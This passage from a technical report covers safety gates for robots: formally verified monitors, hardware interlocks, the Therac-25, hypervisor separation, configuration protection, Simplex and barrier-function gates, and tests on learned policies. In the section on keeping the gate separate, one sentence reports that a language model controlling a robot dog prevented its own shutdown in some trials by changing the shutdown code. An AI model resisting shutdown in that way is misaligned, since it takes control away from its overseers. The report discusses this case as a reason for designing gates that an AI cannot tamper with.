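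In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) went on to check a complete safety program that keeps people out of the radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany. One team wrote the requirements, another wrote the program and a third checked it. The program relied on ready-made functions from the manufacturer, Siemens, which keeps their code hidden. One function raises an error if two signals stay in the wrong combination for too long, and holds the error until someone acknowledges it.

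To include this function in the proof, the checking team had to simulate it, record what it did in each program cycle, and write a copy of about 100 lines that imitated it. They then used PLCverif to confirm that the copy matched the recordings. The proof about the whole program therefore assumes that the hidden function also behaves like the copy in situations that nobody simulated.

Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement did not fully describe it. In one simplified example, a diagram showed how a machine changes from manual to automatic mode and from manual to forced mode, but not what happens if both requests arrive at once. The example gate's order of priority determines in advance how such ties are resolved.

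A bounded model checker examines only a set number of program cycles, so it can miss a fault that appears later. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) notes that PLCverif can also use a checker that gives unbounded proofs, which cover runs of any length.

Engineers have used model checking on robots too. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a ground vehicle for radiation inspection with a safety wrapper around its controller. If the radiation dose passes a critical threshold, the vehicle enters a mode in which it halts and waits for people to recover it. This mode corresponds to power off in the example gate, because the vehicle cannot leave it by itself. The model also includes time, so the checker can examine deadlines as well as the order of events.

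### Theorem proving

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't check every value one by one. A theorem prover helps people construct a mathematical proof and checks each inference in it. The argument about power off was a small proof of this kind, based on a property that is true now and that every possible step preserves.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a prover on a broad class of obstacle-avoidance controllers. Their models combine the controller's decisions with the robot's physical motion between decisions. They first had to define a safe robot, since no controller can prevent someone from running into a robot that is standing still. Three of their definitions build on each other:

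| Definition | What the proof rules out | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Collisions with stationary obstacles | They do not move |
| Passive safety | Collisions while the robot is moving | A known maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | Also stopping where an obstacle has no room to avoid the robot | Also a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |

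Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, start from a formula for passive safety that other researchers had proved with a related tool. The robot may proceed only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1) × (A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed, and ε the time between two checks. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle travels while the robot brakes. The third covers the worst case between checks, in which the robot accelerates for the whole interval and then has to brake from a higher speed.

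If a robot moving at 1 m/s can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s², a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, and the gate checks every 0.02 seconds, the terms are 0.25, 0.80 and 0.08 metres, so the robot needs 1.13 metres of separation. This calculation is similar to the separation formula for the example arm. The proof covers all values of these quantities, so an engineer who fits different brakes can change one number without redoing the proof.

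### Proofs about the code that runs

A correct formula can still become an incorrect program, for example because of rounding. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so a distance very close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it.

Zaliva and colleagues set out to prove that whenever the exact formula gives "unsafe", the program does too. They assumed limits on the inputs, such as a robot speed of at most 20 m/s, calculated the largest possible rounding error, and added a margin to the comparison to cover it. The margin is about a thousandth of a nanometre, so the robot will hardly ever stop because of it. The result was 368 lines of low-level code. The whole system behind it has about 80,000 lines of definitions and proofs, about 3,400 of them specific to this monitor. The last step, from low-level code to the machine code that the processor runs, has no proof.

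Another set of tools does cover that step. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), a tool called ModelPlex derives a monitor's conditions from a proved model of the robot, and a second tool, VeriPhy, turns those conditions and a fallback action into machine code. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), theorem provers check the whole chain.

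Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, chose a less laborious method for monitors at NASA. Engineers write a monitor in a small language called Copilot, and a compiler translates it into C. Proving such a compiler correct for all programs can take years, so the team built a tool that checks one translation at a time. It proves that the C program gives the same outputs as the Copilot specification whenever the inputs are the same. Building the tool took just under a year and exposed several faults in the compiler, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

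Monitors checked this way have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof relies on several things the team did not prove correct, including the ordinary C compiler that produces the final machine code. The team used randomised tests and measurements to check limits on running time and memory.

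### Safe-ROS: a gate for a nuclear-inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) combines several of these methods on one robot. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software for connecting a robot's programs. Many ROS packages plan routes or estimate positions with probabilistic methods that nobody has formally verified. Safe-ROS leaves these packages in the task controller and adds a separate safety system that can override the controller.

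The robot is a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini with a laser scanner, intended for routine inspection at a UK nuclear site. The researchers implemented one safety requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The gate has three parts. A Java program takes the shortest distance in each laser scan and reports "too close" if it is below 0.05 metres. A decision program with a single rule responds to "too close" by sending a stop signal and recording that the robot has stopped. A third program, between the task controller and the motors, normally passes on speed commands unchanged, but after a stop signal it sends zero speed instead. Unlike the example gate, this gate needs no reset and passes on commands again once the stop signals cease.

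The researchers used a model checker to prove that whenever the decision program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. For this proof, they replaced the laser data with randomly generated beliefs. For the program in front of the motors, they wrote a simplified model in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny verified that the model starts with no stop requested, records each stop message correctly, and sends zero speed if a stop is in force and the original command otherwise. The program on the robot is written in Python, so the Dafny proof covers only the model of it.

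The proof of the decision program is limited in three ways. The requirement was to stop "immediately", but the model checker could not express explicit times, so the checked property used "eventually" instead. The rule that sends the stop signal also adds the belief that the robot has stopped, whether or not the wheels are still turning. The proof also does not show that 5 centimetres is enough to stop in. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 0.29 m/s.

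The researchers tested some of this in simulation and in the laboratory. In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The gate stopped it so often that the researchers adjusted the route planner to keep the robot away from obstacles, and the gate still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They don't report the number of trials or the stopping distances. The gate and the task controller shared a computer and a laser scanner, although the design calls for separate ones.

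Benjumea and colleagues say that the present function "could be implemented using a hardware cut-off". This concedes a lot to people who favour simple gates, since a cut-off would need no decision program. The researchers justify the more elaborate design by what they want to add later, such as a robot that returns to a door by itself after a hazard.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

The difference between "immediately" and "eventually" corresponds to a theoretical distinction between safety and liveness properties. Any violation of a safety property shows up within a finite history. For example, "the arm never exceeds 1 m/s" is a safety property, because a single reading of 1.2 m/s proves a violation. No finite record can prove a violation of a liveness property such as "the arm eventually delivers the cup", because the arm might still deliver it later.

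The simplest monitor in runtime enforcement theory watches a system and shuts it down just before a violation. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can keep a robot arm from exceeding a speed limit, but it can't ensure that the arm delivers a cup.

Monitors that can also suppress actions or insert their own can enforce more properties. For example, a monitor able to open the gripper could enforce "every grip eventually ends in a release". According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), monitors with both abilities can enforce some liveness properties, but those with a finite number of states can enforce only a restricted class. A gate that guaranteed delivery of the cup would have to be able to deliver it itself, which would make it a second task controller.

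Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually stops", into a safety property that a gate can check. If the requirement is "the robot stops within half a second", a check after half a second shows whether the robot met it. This is why safety standards include response-time requirements.

The theory of software monitors leaves out braking distance. A program can halt between two instructions, but a robot arm needs room to brake, so the gate has to act before the arm reaches the boundary. The gate also controls only the robot, so it can't enforce a rule that nobody ever touches the arm.

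A gate that never lets the arm move would satisfy every safety property in this section, so designers also need evidence that the gate permits useful work. Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that their safe robots can still reach a goal and pass through intersections. Rashid proved that the monitor always picks the mildest response its policy allows.

### What the proof takes for granted

All 128 rows start from five answers, and a proof about the rows assumes those answers are true. If a laser scanner with a dirty window fails to detect someone, the gate correctly follows the row for "no person" and the arm keeps moving. Mitsch and colleagues show that a proof can allow for sensor errors up to a stated size. The robot then has to keep a larger distance, and someone still has to check that the real errors never exceed that size.

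The same is true of the brakes. If wear reduces the ground robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the distance it needs to stop rises from 1.13 to 1.49 metres. A gate set for new brakes would start braking 36 centimetres too late, even though every step of the proof would still be correct. Monitors generated with ModelPlex can help because they also compare the robot's actual motion with the model. But by the time a monitor detects weak brakes, the robot may have no other way to stop.

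Proofs about physical motion also assume that the gate runs on time. If the ground robot's monitor ran every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.02, the robot would need another 32 centimetres. Such a delay can occur when another program occupies the processor, even if the gate's code is correct. Engineers therefore have to find the longest possible delay on the actual hardware, with all the other programs running.

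Finally, the written requirements may lack a rule. The example gate doesn't check the arm's position, so the arm can drive into a wall at just under 1 m/s even if all 128 rows are correct and the hardware and sensors work perfectly.

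## Keeping the gate separate and its limits unchanged

The example gate can have all 128 rows correct and still fail to protect anyone if a command can reach the motors by another route, or if someone raises the speed limit from 1.0 to 10 m/s after the engineers have finished checking the gate. The standard description of this problem in computer security dates from 1972, when a study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* gives three requirements: the monitor checks every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that US government guidance still sets the same requirements. A short table of rules makes a gate small enough to analyse,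 but the hardware it runs on and who can reach it determine whether a command can bypass the gate or an intruder can alter it.

A robot often has several routes to its motors, such as a technician's handheld panel or a connection for remote support. In *Proposal*, a discussion on a forum for robot programmers, one contributor writes that most real failures happen because a command bypasses the gate, not because the gate itself is weak. The contributor recommends sending test commands by routes the designers did not plan for, and repeating the tests with the gate switched off. If the robot still passes, the tests were not measuring the gate.

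Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) describes a fault that gave commands a second route into the company's arms. While a person is moving the arm from the handheld panel, the arm should reject all remote commands. In some software versions, it still accepted them from certain network services, which the settings screen could show as off while they were running. The relevant ports are closed by default, so the danger arose only if an owner had opened them and someone connected from outside while a person was within reach. Universal Robots warned that the fault could be fatal, though it had found the fault in its own tests and had no reports of it from customers.

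A gate that shares a processor with a neural network may also run too late. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, a 2026 paper on road vehicles, recommends dedicated computing resources and fixed execution budgets, because learned models often compete with safety functions for processor time. Suppose a network delays the example gate by 0.3 seconds just as someone crosses the 1.3-metre threshold. The person walks 48 centimetres and the arm moves 30, so the gap shrinks by 78 centimetres before the gate responds. The gate's watchdog timer can't help if it runs on the same stalled processor, so separate hardware has to cut the power when the gate stops sending a regular signal.

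The task controller itself may alter a protection. In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, for example by changing the shutdown code. A gate has the same weakness if the task controller can change its program and limits.

Intruders have reached industrial safety controllers too. In 2017, malware called Triton altered the controllers meant to shut down a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant in an emergency, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Bugs in the malware set off a shutdown, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

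### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing separate hardware is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine. Hospitals had installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the beam absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the machine fired the stronger beam without the filter, the patient received a huge dose. As Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such errors. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software that also ran the machine, in effect moving much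 of the gate into the task controller.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software mishandled such fast edits. The machine fired, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription. The dose reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and it fired again. The prescription was 180 rads. Later simulations put the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second. The patient died five months later.

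The software error that killed people on the Therac-25 was also in the Therac-20, where it went unnoticed because hardware interlocks kept it from hurting anyone. This is unusually direct evidence for a separate interlock. It is weaker evidence against a carefully verified software gate, because the Therac-25 never had one. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

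US regulators concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe, so AECL had to add hardware, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, though they reject software error as the sole explanation for the accidents. A relay is not a separate gate if the task controller can hold it closed. But in *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson reports that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software, or keep them but let software control them.

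### A controller with its own wiring

The greatest separation comes from a relay or small safety controller with its own power supply, sensors and wires to the motor drives. The task controller can send motion commands, but it has no wire that could keep the motors powered when the gate cuts power. If the task controller crashes, runs slowly or is taken over by an intruder, the gate keeps working. An inspector can confirm much of this by tracing the wires.

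Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that separate computers duplicate components and are a poor fit for robots with tight limits on size, weight and power. A separate controller also has only its own sensors. If it needs a position that the main computer works out from camera images, it depends on the main computer again.

### A safety processor on the same chip

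IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer module, combines 14 main processor cores, a graphics processor for neural networks, and a small safety processor called the Functional Safety Island on one chip. The island has its own memory, power rail, clocks, and inputs and outputs, so it can keep working if the main cores hang. Elsewhere on the chip, firewalls restrict traffic between components, monitors track clocks, voltages and temperatures, and self-tests check for hidden faults. The island can run a simple fixed gate, or NVIDIA's software for acting on signals from cameras around a warehouse.

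For random hardware failures, NVIDIA rates the whole chip as compatible with SIL 2 and the island with SIL 3. It calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning it can form part of a SIL 3 safety function if the sensors, wiring and program are also good enough. *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) uses the word "certified", but NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* advises buyers to go by the current certification documents for their exact configuration. NVIDIA puts a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board, outside the chip, so its design does not rely on the island alone.

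### Partitions on one processor

A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor called CLARE, on an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, to separate a gate from a neural network. The network runs in a "rich" domain under Linux. The gate runs in a "safe" domain, which controls the motors and the sensors that the gate needs. The rich domain can send its proposed commands to the safe domain only through a message channel.

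The researchers first tried this on a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep upright. Linux ran on three processor cores and the gate ran on a separate one. The gate calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm. An index of 0 means the pendulum is balanced, and 1 means a simple backup controller might no longer be able to save it. The gate switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only once it fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not keep alternating. It also checked that the network's outputs were recent, in case Linux missed a deadline.

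Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the limit was 4. The network had only 769 parameters, so a much larger one would probably miss the deadline at times and lose control to the backup. Even at its slowest, the gate took less than 0.004 milliseconds to calculate the index and choose a controller, so nearly all the delay and its variation came from outside the gate's calculation.

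The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. As obstacles came closer, the gate limited the speed to 1.5 and then 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The gate slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course. This attack altered only the commands, which the gate is designed to limit. The researchers did not try to break through the hypervisor, so the test provides little evidence of how well the partition would withstand a real intruder.

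The rover was also harder to partition. Each network and USB port had to belong to a single domain, and the gate needed two cores and a stripped-down Linux to run its sensor software. The gate therefore runs on top of far more code than it did on the pendulum, where it used a small real-time operating system.

### What sharing a chip saves and risks

Sharing a chip saves weight, power and wiring, and allows fast communication between the domains. On the rover, over 99% of test messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds. But sharing a chip also risks a common-cause failure, in which one event disables parts that were supposed to fail independently. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a separate clause requiring designers to avoid such failures, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

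A small shared cause can undo most of the benefit of redundancy. The two channels in the earlier example each fail one time in 1,000. If 1% of each channel's failures come from something that affects both, such as overheating, they fail together about 11 times in a million instead of once.

| Where the gate runs | What it still shares with the task controller |
|---|---|
| Its own controller | The motor drives and the surroundings |
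| A safety processor on the same chip | Also the silicon and its heat |
| A partition under a hypervisor | Also power, clocks, memory chips and the hypervisor |

With partitions, engineers must also verify the hypervisor, because an error in it could expose the gate. Hypervisors of this type are small compared with Linux, but far larger than a table of 128 rows.

For an arm bolted to a factory floor, the case for sharing is weak. A gate with four states and five yes-or-no inputs needs hardly any computing power, and one more box in the cabinet adds no weight to the arm. Sharing makes more sense for a battery-powered robot that has to carry all its hardware, or for a gate that needs results from the main computer anyway.

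### Protecting the limits

Separating the gate from the task controller keeps the controller from changing the limits, but people still have to set and sometimes change them. In the procedure in ABB's *Product manual* for one of its arms, a technician validates the settings and signs a safety report, and then the person responsible for safety approves the result and locks the configuration. If someone runs the arm in automatic mode with the settings unlocked, a warning appears, whereas a stricter gate would prevent the arm from starting.

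The configuration also has a checksum, a short number calculated from the settings. Changing a limit almost always changes this number, so an inspector can compare the number with the approved one instead of reading every setting. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* lets external hardware monitor the checksum.

A checksum catches accidental changes to the settings, but an intruder who can write new settings may also be able to write a matching checksum. A digital signature gives stronger protection. The responsible engineer signs the settings with a secret key kept off the robot. The gate checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures, and rejects any settings that fail the check.

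Neither a checksum nor a signature can detect a wrong number that someone has approved. Neuron Automation, which makes an editor for safety settings, warns that the editor runs on an ordinary PC whose faults could introduce errors. If an engineer types 0.25 and the PC stores 2.5 before the engineer signs, the checksum and signature will both match the wrong limit, so the engineer has to read the value back from the gate and test it on the arm.

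Access rights determine who can make changes. Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* requires a password for the safety settings, and Kollmorgen's *SAFE.VERIFYFW* describes a motor drive that requires a user name, password and checksum for new safety firmware. A log should record each change, with the old and new values, the time and the name of the person who made it. Therac-25 users asked for a printed record to help them diagnose faults, and AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

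Some controllers also have a physical key switch that someone must turn before the controller accepts changes. According to Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important*, the key at the plant Triton hit had been left in the position that allows changes. The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in that position.

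### Patching a connected robot

A robot on a network needs security patches quickly, but any change to its gate calls for new checks. Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* tells owners to install the latest software and then verify their programs. Owners who install a patch at once may be relying on a gate that nobody has tested in their own cell, while waiting leaves the robot with a security flaw that others already know about.

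Flawed controllers can stay in use for years after a correction is available. The manufacturer of the controllers that Triton attacked released a corrected version in June 2018, and in March 2022 the FBI warned that older ones were still in use. Rushing repairs is also risky. Irvine recounts that the Air Force study found that vendors' repairs usually introduced new flaws. After the Therac-25 accidents, AECL sent regulators test data that seemed to prove that its correction did not work. Leveson and Turner report that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and that nobody noticed until a reviewer at the regulator did.

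Running the network software and the gate on different hardware eases the conflict, because the owner can patch the network software at once and leave the gate's code and proofs untouched. Engineers still have to confirm that the patch has not opened a new route to the motors. Patching a hypervisor is more awkward because both the network software and the gate depend on it.

When the gate itself needs a patch, the owner can take the robot off the network until engineers have checked the new version. This would have removed the outside connection that made the Universal Robots fault dangerous. Small gates are quick to recheck, because a computer can go through 128 rows almost instantly. Engineers then repeat the tests at the boundaries, measure the stopping time again and compare the settings with the approved ones.

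They also need to revisit the risk assessment, which Universal Robots describes as an iterative process. An update can make this necessary even if it doesn't change the gate. If a new task controller lets the arm pick up knives, every checksum will still match, but the engineers chose the gate's force and distance limits for an arm that carried cups.

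## The case for computing the limits from a model of the robot

Control theorists object that a fixed limit must be set for the worst case, which makes it too strict the rest of the time. The example gate stops the arm when a person is 1.3 metres away, however slowly the arm is moving. A gate that computes its limits from a model of the robot overrides the task controller only when waiting any longer would leave the robot unable to stop in time.

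The automatic system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot is a gate of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements had an order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranked above preventing collisions because pilots could turn the system off, and one of them said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible recovery. A fixed minimum altitude could not do this, because the height an aircraft needs to recover depends on its speed and dive angle.

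### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and can brake at 2 m/s². A robot moving at speed v needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, so it may move at up to √(2 × 2 × 0.5) = 1.41 m/s. If 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes act, the robot first travels another 0.1 × v metres. The condition becomes

0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 0.5

and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.23 m/s. The same calculation gives a different limit at each distance:

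| Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.81 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.23 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.46 m/s |

If the robot has to work as close as 0.1 metres from the wall, a single speed limit for the whole zone has to be 0.46 m/s. At that speed, the robot takes 4.1 seconds to move from 2 metres to 0.1 metres from the wall. If it follows the computed limit instead, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, it takes 1.5 seconds.

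A fixed gate can use more than one limit. With 1.23 m/s allowed beyond 0.5 metres and 0.46 m/s closer in, the trip takes 2.2 seconds, so one extra zone recovers nearly three quarters of the lost time. For a single wall, that may be good enough. Zones become impractical when the safe speed depends on many quantities at once, such as the angles of several joints, the load and the position of a moving person. Ten zones for each of six quantities would make a million combinations, and an engineer would have to set a limit for each combination.

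### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller in time

In the Simplex architecture, the gate replaces unsafe commands with those of a simple, verified backup controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to the 1990s. Because the backup works differently from the task controller, the two are less likely to share a design error than two copies of the same controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in particular.

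The hard part is switching to the backup early enough. Engineers work out the recoverable states, those from which the backup can keep the robot safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule. Engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the robot's state could move in one time step, and the gate switches to the backup when the state leaves this smaller set.

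Another version looks one step ahead. Suppose the gate checks every 0.1 seconds, its brakes act at once, and the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall, moving at 1.2 m/s. The task controller commands the robot to hold that speed. One step later the robot would be 0.38 metres away, where it could still stop from 1.23 m/s, so the gate passes the command. At the next check, holding speed would bring the robot to 0.26 metres, where the limit is 1.02 m/s, so the gate switches to the backup. The backup brakes fully, and the robot stops 2 centimetres from the wall.

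Switching between two controllers is efficient but abrupt, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that doing it repeatedly can wear out the motors. A common remedy is to return control only once the robot is well inside the safe region, as the gate on the motorised pendulum did.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. Its gate checks the backup's plan while the machine runs and relies on the plan only if it passes. In one of its case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes output unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevent collisions.

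### Reachability checks with a stored stop

For a robot that moves along one line, the recoverable states fit into a formula. For an arm with seven joints, calculating them in advance can be intractable. The gate can instead check only the stopping manoeuvre that the robot would use next. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes such a cycle for robot arms:

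1. The gate takes the next short piece of the motion that the task controller wants.
2. It adds a complete stopping manoeuvre to the end of that piece.
3. It calculates every place that the arm and any person could occupy until the arm stands still.
4. If the two regions never overlap, the arm carries out the short piece and the gate stores the stopping manoeuvre. If they could overlap, the arm carries out the manoeuvre that the gate stored earlier.

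The proof is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which is safe. At each step it either gains a newly checked way to stop or uses the one it already has, so it always has a checked way to stop.

The calculation treats each part of the arm and each part of a person's body as a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) and makes the person's capsules grow with time. If a hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s and the sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres, half a second later the hand could be anywhere within 85 centimetres of its measured position. An arm that stops in a tenth of a second has to avoid a much smaller region.

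A gate of this kind tends to stop the robot more often than necessary. *X-Safe* (2026) notes that fallbacks that stop the robot make it worse at its tasks, and that reachability checks with simplified robot shapes make it difficult to do close work such as grasping in clutter. If the gate's model of the gripper is 2 centimetres too wide on each side, the gate will keep the gripper out of some gaps it would fit through.

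### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the robot with brakes of 2 m/s² and no delay, a suitable choice is

h = 4d − v²

where d is the distance to the wall. It reaches zero when the robot needs all the remaining distance to stop. The gate then enforces one inequality at every step:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

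Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but does not allow it to fall at the edge, where h is zero, so the robot cannot cross.

The inequality limits how the robot may accelerate. If a is its acceleration towards the wall, h changes at a rate of −4v − 2va, and rearranging gives

a ≤ αh/(2v) − 2

At 0.5 metres and 1 m/s, h equals 1. If α is 2 per second, the robot has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. If α is 4, it may hold its speed, and if α is 10, it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At the edge, the limit is −2 m/s², or full braking, for any α. A smaller α therefore makes corrections earlier and gentler.

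An arm has several commands to choose at once and may face several hazards, each with its own inequality. At every step, the gate solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (actual command − desired command)², subject to all the inequalities

This is a quadratic program, and standard software can solve a small one in milliseconds. If the desired command satisfies every inequality, the solution is that command. The wall example has only one inequality, so the solution is the smaller of the desired acceleration and the limit.

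Hobbs and colleagues say that the main difficulty is finding a good h, because it must be possible to satisfy the inequality from every state that h classifies as safe. Distance to the wall alone would not work as h for a robot that controls its acceleration, because the rate at which the distance shrinks depends on the robot's current speed, which acceleration cannot change instantly. Researchers can also learn h from data, which makes the gate at least partly learned.

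### ATACOM: reshaping the action

ATACOM is short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold". Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, place it between a large robot policy and the motors. Engineers write each limit as a formula, such as "the gripper's height above the table is never negative". ATACOM combines these formulas into a surface, the constraint manifold, on which every point respects all the limits. At each step it calculates the directions that run along this surface, and the policy's action can only choose among them. The result has three parts:

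safe action = drift correction + error correction + B × proposed action

The drift correction compensates for motion that the robot would make without any command. The error correction acts only if a disturbance has pushed the robot past a limit, and brings the robot back within it. The matrix B reshapes the policy's action. Close to the table, for example, it shrinks the downward part of a movement and leaves the sideways part mostly unchanged.

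ATACOM does not have to solve an optimisation problem, so it can run faster than the policy. In the experiments with a robot arm, the policy produced 15 actions per second and ATACOM updated its corrections 60 times per second. The method requires a model of how the robot responds to commands, and limits that are known beforehand and expressed as smooth formulas.

### Tests on learned policies

Tölle and colleagues first tested ATACOM with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a Franka arm that had to pick up objects and put them in a box. They fine-tuned π0 on about 300 human demonstrations, all of them safe. Every run with ATACOM was safe, but without it the arm often hit the table in the easiest task and knocked over obstacles in the other two.

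The gate did little harm to the robot's performance. In the easiest task it raised the success rate, because an arm that doesn't hit the table gets a better grip. Success fell slightly in the other two tasks, more clearly in the one with up to three obstacles. The average time for a successful run rose from 23 to 25 seconds, and for a ball beside a large carton it rose from 23 to 30. But the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves, so that the gate had reliable data in every run. The experiment therefore tests the gate's calculations but hardly tests whether a robot could find the obstacles on its own.

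Air hockey is a faster test. An Octo policy, another general-purpose robot model, controlled a Kuka arm that had to hit a puck into a goal without pressing the mallet into the table or exceeding its joint limits. The researchers ran 500 simulated attempts at each of several stages of training. The arm broke no limits with ATACOM but broke them heavily without it, though the policy had trained only on safe examples. It scored about equally often either way. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), a shorter paper by Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, reports that in tests on the physical robot, the violations without ATACOM grew with more training. This is good evidence that imitating safe behavior is not enough to make a policy safe.

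In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a reachability gate called PACS on diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into a sequence of actions. PACS turns each sequence into a smooth path and checks a stopping manoeuvre up to 1,000 times per second. It can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off the path. The policies receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slowed arm gives them the same kind of input as one at full speed.

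A Franka arm worked next to a person in three tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task, policy and gate setting:

| Task and policy | Success without gate | Success with gate | Time in violation without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
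| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

There were no violations with the gate. A violation can occur without contact. In the sorting task, it means the arm was moving when a person could have reached it before it stopped. The other two tasks involve contact, so the gate instead limits impact energy to 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a trapped hand and 0.001 for an eye. If the moving parts had an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these limits would correspond to speeds of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 m/s. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

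The gate enforces the same calculation that defines a violation, so a result of zero violations shows that the gate worked as designed, but not that the assumptions about people's speed or the sensors' accuracy were right.

### Slowing down or steering away

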